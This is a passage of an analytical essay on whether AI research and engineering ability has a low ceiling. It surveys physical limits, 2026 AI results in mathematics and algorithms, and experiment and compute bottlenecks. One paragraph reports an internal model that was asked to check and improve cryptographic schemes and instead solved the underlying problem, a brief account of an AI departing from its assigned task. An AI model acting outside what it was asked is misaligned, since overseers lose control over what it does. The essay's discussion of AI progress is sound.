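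Over a longer period, engineers made much of their progress by raising the limit itself. Turbomachinery International's *Modern Gas Turbine Combined Cycle* (2013) gives figures for the first commercial gas turbine to generate electricity, which opened in Switzerland in 1939. It had an efficiency of 17.4% and compressed air to 4.4 times its original pressure. For an ideal gas turbine, efficiency depends only on this pressure ratio, r:

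ideal efficiency = 1 − 1 / r^(2/7)

The ideal efficiency of the 1939 machine was therefore about 35%, and it achieved half of that. Gülen's example of an advanced modern turbine has a pressure ratio of 22, an ideal efficiency of 58.7% and an actual efficiency of 41.4%, or 71% of the ideal. So the limit rose by a factor of 1.7, and the share of it that engineers achieved rose by a factor of 1.4. Engineers could use higher pressures because they had found materials and cooling methods that let turbines run much hotter.

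Gas turbine plants then went from about 41% to over 60% efficiency by adding a second engine, a steam turbine that runs on the gas turbine's exhaust heat. Further gains are harder. In Gülen's example, removing every avoidable loss would bring the gas turbine alone to 53.4%. The rest of the gap to the ideal comes from burning the fuel, which no design of this kind can avoid.

### Multiplying matrices

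Most of the computation in training an AI model is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Engineers have therefore spent a lot of effort on the small programs, called kernels, that do this on AI chips. A chip's peak speed is the speed it would reach if all its arithmetic units were always busy at full clock speed. *EmuGEMM* (2026) describes a kernel for 8-bit whole numbers that reaches 81% of the peak on Nvidia's B200 chip, so even a perfect kernel could be only 23% faster.

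Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, report that good kernels already keep the main arithmetic units busy about 95% of the time on large matrices. The chip still falls short of its peak because it reaches its power limit, about 1,000 watts for a B200, and slows its clock to stay within it. The running time is then roughly

time = energy used / power limit

Programmers had treated moving data around the chip as free if it happened while the arithmetic units were working, but it still uses energy, about 18% of the total in one standard kernel. Liu and colleagues wrote a kernel that moves less data. On one large multiplication, it took 0.6% more clock cycles than Nvidia's best kernel but ran 5.2% faster, because the chip ran at a higher clock speed. The average gain on a B200 across 60 matrix sizes was 4.9%.

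Those gains are small, but an exhaustive search through Nvidia's existing kernels could not have found them. Engineers had to notice that energy was now the real constraint. Reducing data movement further would gain little, though. It accounts for 12.6% of the new kernel's energy, so even eliminating it, which is impossible, would make the kernel at most about 14% faster.

An AI system found somewhat more room for improvement on an older chip, the A100. In *CUDA-L2*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write kernels by rewarding it for speed. For each of 1,000 combinations of matrix sizes, they compared the AI's kernel with the fastest of up to 100 candidates from Nvidia's library. The AI's kernels were 11.4% faster on average, and were faster in 793 of the 1,000 cases. Much of this advantage may come from tuning each case separately, which human engineers don't have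 time to do, rather than from better ideas.

The larger gains came from changing how the chip does the calculation. *EmuGEMM* uses fast 8-bit arithmetic to imitate more precise arithmetic. On a B200, this was 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's routine for one common format, at comparable accuracy. For high-precision complex numbers, it was up to 5.5 times as fast as the native routine, probably a far larger gain than tuning that routine could have produced.

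### Where the limit is far away

Computer chips are much further from the limit on energy. Landauer's bound, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. If a B200 uses its full 1,000 watts to perform the 3,654 trillion operations a second that *EmuGEMM* reports, each operation takes about 3 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or about a hundred million times the bound for one bit. The true gap is smaller because each operation erases many bits. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the possible improvement in chip technology at about a factor of a million.

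Forethought estimates that only about two of those six orders of magnitude are available with the current kind of chip. The rest would need different hardware. Cannell's estimate for a reliable switch puts the practical limit for conventional computers about 50 times above Landauer's, though reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits, could in principle go below it. Either way, computers have far more room for improvement than gas turbines, where a perfect design would produce about a fifth more electricity from the same fuel.

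Experts disagree about where the limit is for molecular manufacturing. In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed factories full of tiny machines that would build products by pressing reactive molecules together in the right places. Nobody has built one, and the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001) that nobody ever could. He reasoned that a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, so a machine would need more "fingers" than can fit around them. He also argued that the fingers would stick to whatever they were moving, because they are made of atoms too.

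Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. He pointed out that the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, already assembles molecules in a precise order. Smalley answered that biological machinery works in water and can make only a limited range of materials. *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review by the US National Research Council, concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what range of reactions, speeds and error rates such systems could achieve.

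Unlike Shannon, neither Smalley nor Drexler had a proof. If Smalley was right, a far better engineer would fail to build a molecular assembler just as people have, but if Drexler was right, the lack of progress reflects a lack of skill, money or interest, and a much better engineer might make a big difference. The ribosome proves that some kind of assembler is possible, but it is weak evidence for a factory that makes hard materials without water.

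### Does each step cost more than the last?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) provides the best-known evidence that progress gets harder. It examines Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Sustaining this trend took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. The paper also found falling research productivity in farming and medicine, and estimated that the US must double its research effort every 13 years just to maintain its economic growth rate.

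There were about 21 doublings in that period, so each one took roughly 15% more researchers than the one before. Difficulty rose steadily, with no sudden barrier. An 18-fold increase in researchers is a little over four doublings, so density doubled about five times for every doubling of effort. Forethought reports the same ratio for computing power per dollar. If the trend continued, a workforce ten times as productive as today's could keep up the pace for about 17 more doublings before the growing difficulty used up its advantage.

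Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so money spent on equipment counts as extra researchers. Some of the spending was also for things other than fitting more transistors on a chip. And a field that grows so much may have to hire less able researchers, in which case the count exaggerates how much harder the problems became. Alexey Guzey and colleagues (2021) argued that total factor productivity, which the economy-wide estimate uses, is a poor measure of innovation. That criticism doesn't affect the figure for chips, which is based on a count of transistors.

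Even if the 18-fold figure is roughly right, it doesn't mean chips were near a physical limit, since they are still about a factor of a million from Landauer's limit. Coding theorists, by contrast, went from 17% above the minimum power to less than 1% above it in eight years, because they had found the right kind of code. So neither growing difficulty nor fast progress is good evidence of how close a limit is. Progress may get harder for one particular method, such as shrinking transistors, rather than for the whole field.

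### Limits on products and limits on engineers

The table shows the most that a perfect engineer could gain without changing the product.

| Product | Best result so far | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting code | 0.9% above the minimum power | 0.9% less power |
| Gas-fired power plant | About 82% of the limit for its temperature | About 22% more electricity |
| 8-bit matrix multiplication on a B200 | 81% of peak speed | 23% more speed |
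| Energy per computing operation | About a million times the limit | About a million times less energy |

The low-ceiling claim is trivially true for the first three products, as it is for nearly optimal travelling salesman tours, because there is little left to gain. If AI engineers levelled off at these tasks, we would learn almost nothing about the limits of engineering ability.

A limit on a product also applies only while its assumptions hold, and a good engineer can often change them. Shannon's formula gives the limit for a fixed bandwidth. A signal with unlimited bandwidth could use less than half as much energy per bit as one that carries two bits per second per hertz. A fuel cell makes electricity without first turning the fuel into heat, so the Carnot limit doesn't apply to it. These alternatives have their own limits and drawbacks, and sometimes the old product is still the best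 choice. But the steam turbine and the imitation of precise arithmetic both brought much larger gains than further tuning could have.

We should therefore expect the lead of a very able AI engineer to differ greatly between fields. It would be small where the best product is already near its limit and nobody wants a different one, and could be very large where current designs are far from any known limit. Even in a mature field, a product can be near its limit on one measure and far from it on others. Gülen notes that a gas plant's average efficiency in realistic operation is several percentage points below its official rating, because plants often run at part load or in hot weather. Gülen also considers quick starts and good efficiency at low output at least as important as record efficiency as wind and solar power grow, and engineers can still improve both.

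## What has AI done with problems that defeated experts?

For most hard problems, nobody has proved how good a solution could be. So when experts have failed at one for a long time, the problem may be intrinsically hard, or they may have lacked something that a better mind would have. AI gives us a way to tell which, because it should get stuck in the same places as the experts if the problem itself is the obstacle.

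In 2026 AI solved several problems that had defeated experts. A solution proves that some mind could solve the problem, but not that the AI reasons better than an expert. The AI may have worked for longer or tried more ideas, or a person may have supplied the hard part. So for each result we need to know how the AI found the answer and what people contributed.

### Two barriers in algorithm design

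The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For a list of n numbers, the textbook method takes a number of steps proportional to n². The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the standard methods take about n³ steps for n points. Decades of research had produced only small savings, which never lowered the exponents 2 and 3. Computer scientists came to assume that nobody could lower them, and argued from this assumption that many other problems were hard too.

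*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions with methods that take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for shortest paths. Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, discovered the central algorithm.

Both problems depend on multiplying a tall, thin matrix by a short, wide one when only some entries of the product matter. Calculating the whole product wastes work on the other entries, but calculating the useful ones separately takes even longer. Fast multiplication methods repeatedly split a large product into smaller ones, like a branching tree. Claude's algorithm follows only the branches that lead to a useful entry. This would not work well with most multiplication methods, but Claude applied it to one that Don Coppersmith published in 1982. In that method, many entries share the same branches, so fairly few branches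 cover all the useful entries.

The main ingredients were therefore more than forty years old. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches, using a later set of formulas by Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd among others, and had failed.

An Anthropic employee asked Claude, in the form of an internal research model, to check and improve some cryptographic schemes that rely on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a faster way to solve that problem, writing 16 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the algorithm and worked out further consequences. To get from the matrix problem to 3SUM and shortest paths, they relied mainly on connections that human researchers had published since about 2010.

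People on either side of the argument about a ceiling could cite this result. The table shows how much time the lower exponent saves on 3SUM, if we ignore everything else that affects the running time.

| Numbers in the list | Gain in speed |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.1% |
| 1 billion | 1.7% |
| 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe | 16% |
| 10³⁷⁶ | 100% |

In practice even these gains would disappear, because each step of the new method has a fixed overhead that the paper calls "enormous". The experts were wrong that the barrier was exactly at 2, but someone who believes in a low ceiling can reply that they were off by less than a thousandth.

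The exponents will probably fall further. The first step from the matrix problem to shortest paths loses half of the saving in the exponent, and the second loses two thirds of what is left. Researchers designed such steps to prove that problems were hard, and any saving was enough for that. Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe a fairly easy change that would avoid the second loss and bring the exponent down to about 2.998. Matrix multiplication offers an encouraging precedent. Volker Strassen lowered its exponent from 3 to about 2.81 in 1969, and others have since brought it below 2.372. But Strassen's initial improvement was hundreds of times as large as Claude's.

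The result is good evidence that an AI can find algorithms experts have missed, and that decades of failure are a poor guide to whether a problem has a solution. But it isn't evidence that a better algorithm designer could do much to help people who need to solve 3SUM.

A second refutation is similar. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had suggested that their techniques probably wouldn't work on CNF-SAT, the famous problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. Three weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a restricted form of CNF-SAT, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only when there are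 more than 10^10000 variables.

AI also did much of the checking. According to Anthropic's paper, as quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), AI models wrote the formal proof and other copies of the same models reviewed it. Most arguments from complexity theory depend on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which is still open because a method can be faster than exponential and still far too slow to use.

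### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out. If all the important zeros lie on one particular line, as Riemann thought, the usual estimate of the number of primes below x is never wrong by much more than √x.

In August 2026 Anthropic asked an internal version of Claude to "take a real stab" at proving the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function are on a particular line. Claude failed, but it made progress on the related question of how many of them can be proved to be there. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% are on the line, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had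 60 other copies of itself vet its approaches. Scientific American reports that the people involved did little more than encourage it. Anthropic says two of its mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined the result afterwards.

The number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from approaches of this kind to the hypothesis. Even a figure of 100% would allow exceptions, because a few among infinitely many zeros don't change the percentage. Anthropic didn't expect its techniques to lead to a proof either. Three months later Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis with a different argument, so both Maynard and Anthropic may well have been right about the techniques.

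Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's description of who did what. Mathematicians long ago proved a version of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. In one proof, Sergei Stepanov used differentiation to count how many times a polynomial equals zero at the same point. There is no ordinary way to differentiate a whole number, so the argument has no obvious counterpart for the primes.

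Alpöge thought of combining two very different techniques that already worked together in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then found a substitute for the repeated zeros. It proposed a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the first million whole numbers, the chain would have a thousand links. Alpöge says there were tens of such surprises, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

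He released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after running it through several proof checkers written by different people in different languages.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* observes that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the AI, in this case Alpöge. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, summarises another Quanta article that contrasts Alpöge's months of work with Claude with the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt each. Alpöge also drew on other AI work. His timeline starts on 6 October with a related result from OpenAI and ends on 16 November with a proof of a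 more general form of the hypothesis.

Hardly anyone expected a proof so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date for an AI-assisted proof. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous list that includes this one, by the end of the year. Claude itself gave this kind of effort a 0.05% chance of succeeding within 40 days. Either these forecasters overestimated the problem's difficulty or they underestimated the AI, and either mistake would make experts' opinions about a ceiling less reliable.

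The proof also weakens an objection to the earlier results. AI companies can choose which problems to announce, so a list of successes might include only problems that happened to suit AI. Yudkowsky points out, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis as a test of advanced AI for decades, so nobody picked it because AI had already solved it.

A person might have been able to prove the hypothesis without AI. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours, and Mowshowitz notes that Masullo considers it far from ready. If Masullo or someone else can repair it, the hypothesis was within one person's reach, and Alpöge's proof would be weaker evidence of headroom above human ability.

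### Solutions that people had overlooked

In some cases experts seem to have failed because they were looking in the wrong place. For example, mathematicians had long wondered whether every small patch of the six-dimensional sphere can be described with complex numbers so that all the patches fit together smoothly. With the help of AI, Alpöge found that the answer is yes. Quanta Magazine reports that an influential 1996 paper, which mathematicians now think was wrong, had asserted the opposite and may have discouraged people from trying. Engel, a mathematician, told the magazine that without AI "we all would have died not knowing the answer".

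The physicists Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi were stuck on a problem about jamming, in which a disordered collection of particles suddenly becomes rigid, when they asked Claude for help. Lee (2026) writes in *Claude's Solution to Decades-Long Math Mystery Is 'Essentially Correct,' Physicists Say* that Claude's first proof contained many errors but took the right approach. Parisi and Zamponi used that approach to reach a surprisingly simple solution. In this case Claude was better than the experts at choosing an approach, although they were better at carrying it out.

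A third case is the Jacobian conjecture. Suppose a formula made of polynomials moves every point in space to a new position, and stretches or shrinks volumes by the same non-zero factor everywhere. The conjecture was that another polynomial formula can always move the points back. Alpöge disproved it with Claude Fable 5 on 19 July 2026. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had suggested the problem to him, and that several independent mathematicians have verified the disproof. One formula that breaks the rule is enough to refute a conjecture like this, and checking such a formula is much easier than finding it.

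OpenAI's first well-known result, in May 2026, also disproved a conjecture: Paul Erdős's proposed limit on how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta's *Transformation* quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers, who said that the model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" but that no human deserves credit for the solution.

None of these problems was impossible, so the experts' failures were not evidence of a ceiling. But the solutions may not be evidence of a much better mind, because any new kind of mind, even one no better than ours, would have different blind spots and so would find some things we had missed. If AI succeeds mainly because its blind spots are different, its discoveries should become rarer once it has gone through the problems that people left behind, whereas if it is simply better, it should keep making them, including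 on problems that earlier AI systems failed to solve.

There is one example of the second kind. Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August and succeeded, with Alpöge, in November. However, Alpöge's guidance and OpenAI's October result came in between, so a more able AI may not be the main reason for the success.

### Human plans and AI labour

In other cases, people had a promising plan and AI did the work of carrying it out. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow could "blow up", with some quantity becoming infinite in a finite time. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa realised that a well-chosen outside force on the fluid might cause this. According to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge took up the idea about a year before the solution, using Claude to work through the possibilities. Progress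 was slow until 15 August 2026, when they proved that blow-up can occur in the simpler Euler equations, which leave out friction.

In September OpenAI announced a solution to the full problem that used the same forcing approach. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on it. Córdoba told Scientific American that he and Martínez-Zoroa were "a little bit in shock". Williams reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result in November.

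The Navier–Stokes solution is compatible with a low ceiling on ability. Two people had worked out where to look, and 10,000 agents of roughly human ability might have been able to do the rest. People would still not have done this in practice, because no university could assign 10,000 mathematicians to one problem, but the result depended on the number of agents at least as much as on their ability.

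The records for factoring large numbers depend even less on new ideas. Much of today's encryption is secure only because nobody can quickly find the two prime factors of a very large number. The public record for an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), Eric Lu of the company Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September 2026 and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 on 19 September. Both used AI coding agents, which adapted existing open-source software to graphics chips and ran it on idle machines.

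By the standard estimate for the best known factoring method, factoring an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one. The agents found a cheaper way to do that work, but factoring itself is as hard as before. A good team of programmers could probably have done the same if someone had paid for their time. The GPU programs that Su and colleagues' model wrote are similar, since much of their advantage probably came from extensive tuning.

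Mathematicians also used AI to search for elliptic curves of high rank. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank measures how plentiful its solutions in whole numbers or fractions are. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) notes that the searches used a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Mathematicians most want to know whether ranks have a maximum. Neither they nor AI have settled this, so we can't tell whether 32 is close to a limit.

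The factoring records and GPU programs are closer to most engineers' daily work than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is. They involve a known method, a clear measure of success and a lot of careful adaptation. AI has beaten the previous best results in this kind of work, but largely by doing what people could have done with more time.

### Judgement and perception

AI is still behind people at some tasks that matter for research. In a 2026 test by Anthropic, experts scored 77% at judging proposals for AI safety research, while most AI models scored near chance. Judging proposals is part of research taste, and the AI Futures Model projects that AI's research taste will rise far above the best human level.

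Vision is another weakness. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they also had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those questions than with text.

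These weaknesses can't be signs of an intrinsic ceiling, since people already do better, but they make it harder to generalise from mathematics to engineering. Mathematics, like chess, gives a model quick and reliable feedback, whereas it may take years to find out whether a research proposal was good. An engineer also has to read drawings, notice that a part looks wrong, and avoid the occasional mistake that ruins a long project.

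Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test", which would include much of AI research itself. Williams thinks they may not generalise far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, and imagines AI that can prove the hardest theorems but struggles to plan a wedding. Both could be right about different tasks. If Yudkowsky is right about testable work, AI could become far better than people at designing algorithms and still have only ordinary judgement about whether a new kind of engine is worth building.

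### More hours or better ideas?

The low-ceiling claim compares a single AI with ten experts who have the same number of hours at their own pace. The 3SUM discovery is the easiest to put in these terms, because we know that the model had no help and wrote 16 million tokens, or roughly 12 million words. If an expert thinks at about the speed of speech, or 150 words a minute, thinking that many words would take about 1,300 hours, or eight months of full-time work.

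Ten leading experts with eight months each would probably not have found the algorithm. Many people had studied these problems over several decades, and at least two of them had tried something very similar. On this problem, Claude seems to have done better than the low-ceiling claim allows. But the comparison is biased in Claude's favour, because the company had much more reason to publicise a session that succeeded than one that failed. If it took a thousand sessions on various problems to produce one discovery like this, we should compare all thousand with what experts could achieve in the same total time. The experts also had other things to do, and few of them can have spent eight months on this particular idea.

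The work on the zeta function looks more like a department's than one person's, because 60 copies of Claude vetted its approaches. But most of its 650 failed ideas would be useless to a mathematician who couldn't tell which of the remaining ones was worth pursuing. Trying many things can replace judgement only when someone can recognise success, which is unusually easy in mathematics.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the case where it is hardest to tell how much depended on hours of work and how much on ideas. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A mathematician writing ten pages every working day would need about a century to produce that many. A hundred mathematicians could do it in a year, but only if somebody had already worked out what they should write.

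Alpöge suspects that others will simplify the proof enormously, perhaps very soon. If they shorten it to a few hundred pages, it will look like the 3SUM algorithm, a set of ideas that people could have had but didn't. That would suggest that AI had better judgement than the many experts who had tried, or at least that Alpöge and Claude did together. If the proof stays enormous, no one person could have written it in a lifetime, and Claude's advantage may have been mainly in how much it could write and keep consistent. Experts can't yet tell which is the case. One told Quanta that Alpöge's outline seemed to be the work of "an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

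Keeping a very long argument consistent also depends partly on quality. Ten experts who each understand a tenth of a proof may not notice that two of the parts rely on incompatible assumptions, however many hours they have. Similarly, large engineering projects often go wrong because separate teams design parts that don't work together. A single AI that could keep a whole aircraft or chip design in mind might avoid many of those failures without being better than a human specialist at any one part.

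## How much of engineering progress depends on ability?

An engineer who could keep a whole aircraft design in mind would still have to build and test it. If building, testing and waiting take up most of a project's time, even a far better engineer might finish only slightly sooner. A high ceiling on ability would then matter much less than it seems to.

### Faster thinking and fewer experiments

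The computer engineer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computer's work helps only as much as the other parts allow. The same rule, now called Amdahl's law, applies to engineering projects. If thinking takes up a fraction p of a project's time, and the thinking becomes s times as fast, the speed of the whole project rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If experiments take half of a project's time, even instant thinking only doubles its speed, and if they take 90%, the project goes just 11% faster.

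AI companies already have this problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because Claude wrote most of it. If people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, review will become the bottleneck. Tasks that AI can't do at all have a similar effect, which Tadepalli (2026) models in detail in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

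However, Amdahl's law assumes that the other work stays the same, and a better engineer may need fewer experiments. The table shows what would happen to a 12-month project if an engineer could think instantly, needed only a third as many experiments, or both.

| Engineer | Thinking | Experiments | Total | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 1 |
| Thinks instantly | 0 | 6 months | 6 months | 2 times |
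| Needs a third as many experiments | 6 months | 2 months | 8 months | 1.5 times |
| Both | 0 | 2 months | 2 months | 6 times |

Running the same mind on a faster chip can never do better than the second row. Once thinking takes almost no time, the only way to go faster is to learn more from each experiment or make experiments quicker, and both take skill. So slow experiments can make high ability more valuable if skill can replace some of them. If it can't, the height of the ceiling on ability matters little.

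Second Thoughts considers both a factor of three and a factor of a thousand possible in AI research, and which is right would also depend on how far skill can replace experiments. The factor would be three if each breakthrough depends on information from a lot of straightforward earlier work, and a thousand if people keep missing breakthroughs they could have made with the data they already had. In the 12-month project, an AI that thinks instantly would be three times as fast if it could avoid a third of the experiments. To be a thousand times as fast, it would have to learn as much from one experiment as people learn from 500.

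### How many experiments can skill save?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared how well people and AI models proposed experiments for eight problems in AI research, such as choosing training data. The same AI coding agent carried out all the experiments, so the participants' own programming ability made no difference. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human expert on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

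If that figure held for the 12-month project, an AI that also thought instantly would be 4.6 times as fast as an ordinary engineer. That is more than a factor of three, but the experiment favoured AI in some ways. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and results that were easy to check. They recruited 24 experts, about three per problem, so the model did not have to beat ten of the best researchers working together. It could also do any amount of thinking within the 120-hour time limit.

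The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months. This is probably because later experiments usually add less than early ones, so a model with slightly better ideas can reach an expert's final score much sooner.

Skill can also reduce the computing time each experiment needs. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But the gains would be far smaller for code that engineers have already optimised, like the matrix programs that run at 81% of a chip's peak speed.

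Researchers can save computing power by testing ideas on small models, provided the results also hold for large ones. In another Anthropic project, AI agents worked on how to use a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing power. However, their method did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells. A better researcher might have foreseen this, or might have needed an expensive test to find out.

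Some discoveries may be impossible to foresee. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* describes AI research as messy and dependent on intuition. While developing the Tülu 3 language models, researchers found that a small dataset for teaching the models to follow instructions also improved their mathematics, which the essay calls "a lucky find". One commenter replied that AI able to do the whole job of an AI researcher could also do the messy parts. That may be true, but such an AI would still need to run the experiment if nobody could have predicted the result.

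### Can researchers replace computing power?

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity between research labour and computing power is above one, enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing power. If it is below one, progress has a maximum speed, however much labour a company adds. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates these maximum speeds, assuming labour and computing power start out equally important.

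| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed of progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | No maximum |

The first row gives the same answer as Amdahl's law when experiments take up half the time. An elasticity of about 0.61 would give a maximum speed of three times today's, and one of about 0.91 would give a thousand times. So even with a fairly accurate estimate of the elasticity, we might not be able to tell which of the two possibilities in Second Thoughts is closer to the truth.

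The available estimates are much too uncertain for this. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As chips became cheaper relative to salaries, the companies used far more computing power per employee. This gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which suggested that labour and computing power can easily replace each other.

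Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments nearly as large as a company's biggest training runs, instead of computing power. These experiments had become more expensive because the biggest models grew faster than the price of computing power fell. On this measure the elasticity was about zero, which would mean extra researchers contribute nothing unless they can run more large experiments.

The data can't show which version is right. They include only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year. Calculating the price of computing power differently reduced the higher estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the crucial value of one. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that research always used a third as much computing power as training did. A constant error in that ratio wouldn't matter, but a change in the true ratio over time could make both estimates wrong. In *The Economics of Recursive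 Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call the findings inconclusive.

Better data on these companies still wouldn't show what superhuman researchers could do. The estimates treat all labour as equal in quality, so they measure the effect of hiring more people rather than better ones. Forethought also points out that studies of this kind often cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of labour to equipment, whereas AI could increase the amount of thinking by many orders of magnitude. In one survey, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee, and the median answer was six times. This suggests that quality matters a great deal, but it is only a guess about human employees.

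Forethought thinks the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, partly because an estimate of zero is hard to reconcile with recent history. Over the past ten years, training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so researchers could run fewer experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. If those experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and Forethought sees no sign that it did. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that improved algorithms have brought most of their benefits at large scale, so growth in computing power may have contributed more to this progress than it appears.

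Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Computing power was the limit mentioned most often, coming up in 11 interviews, while data came up in five. Two participants said that checking ideas is a limit, because AI can easily produce many ideas but has trouble telling which are good.

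Checking ideas depends largely on ability, so a better researcher could directly ease that bottleneck. Chips and data are external limits, though a skilled researcher can make better use of both. The interviews are only a rough guide to which limit matters most. Of the 182 people invited, 25 took part, and they spoke before the recent improvement that Jaffe and Sherburn measured. Those who mentioned computing power also disagreed about whether it was an ordinary engineering problem or a physical barrier to explosive growth.

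Too many researchers can also get in one another's way. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that a project's tools for dividing and combining work limit how much effort it can use. This reduces the benefit of running a million copies of an engineer more than it reduces the benefit of having a better one.

### Work that has to leave the data centre

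AI research is unusual because most of its experiments run on computers. In other fields, testing an idea may require building a prototype, treating patients or selling a product. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI systems doing research inside a data centre could not quickly become superintelligent in such fields. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. Reed expects isolated AI systems to keep improving on tests without becoming equally good at the work those tests represent.

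Reed argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice. The internet contains a vast amount of code, which is the finished work itself, but for most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Learning more from each example wouldn't help if there were no relevant examples. Reed doubts, for instance, that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most in its war.

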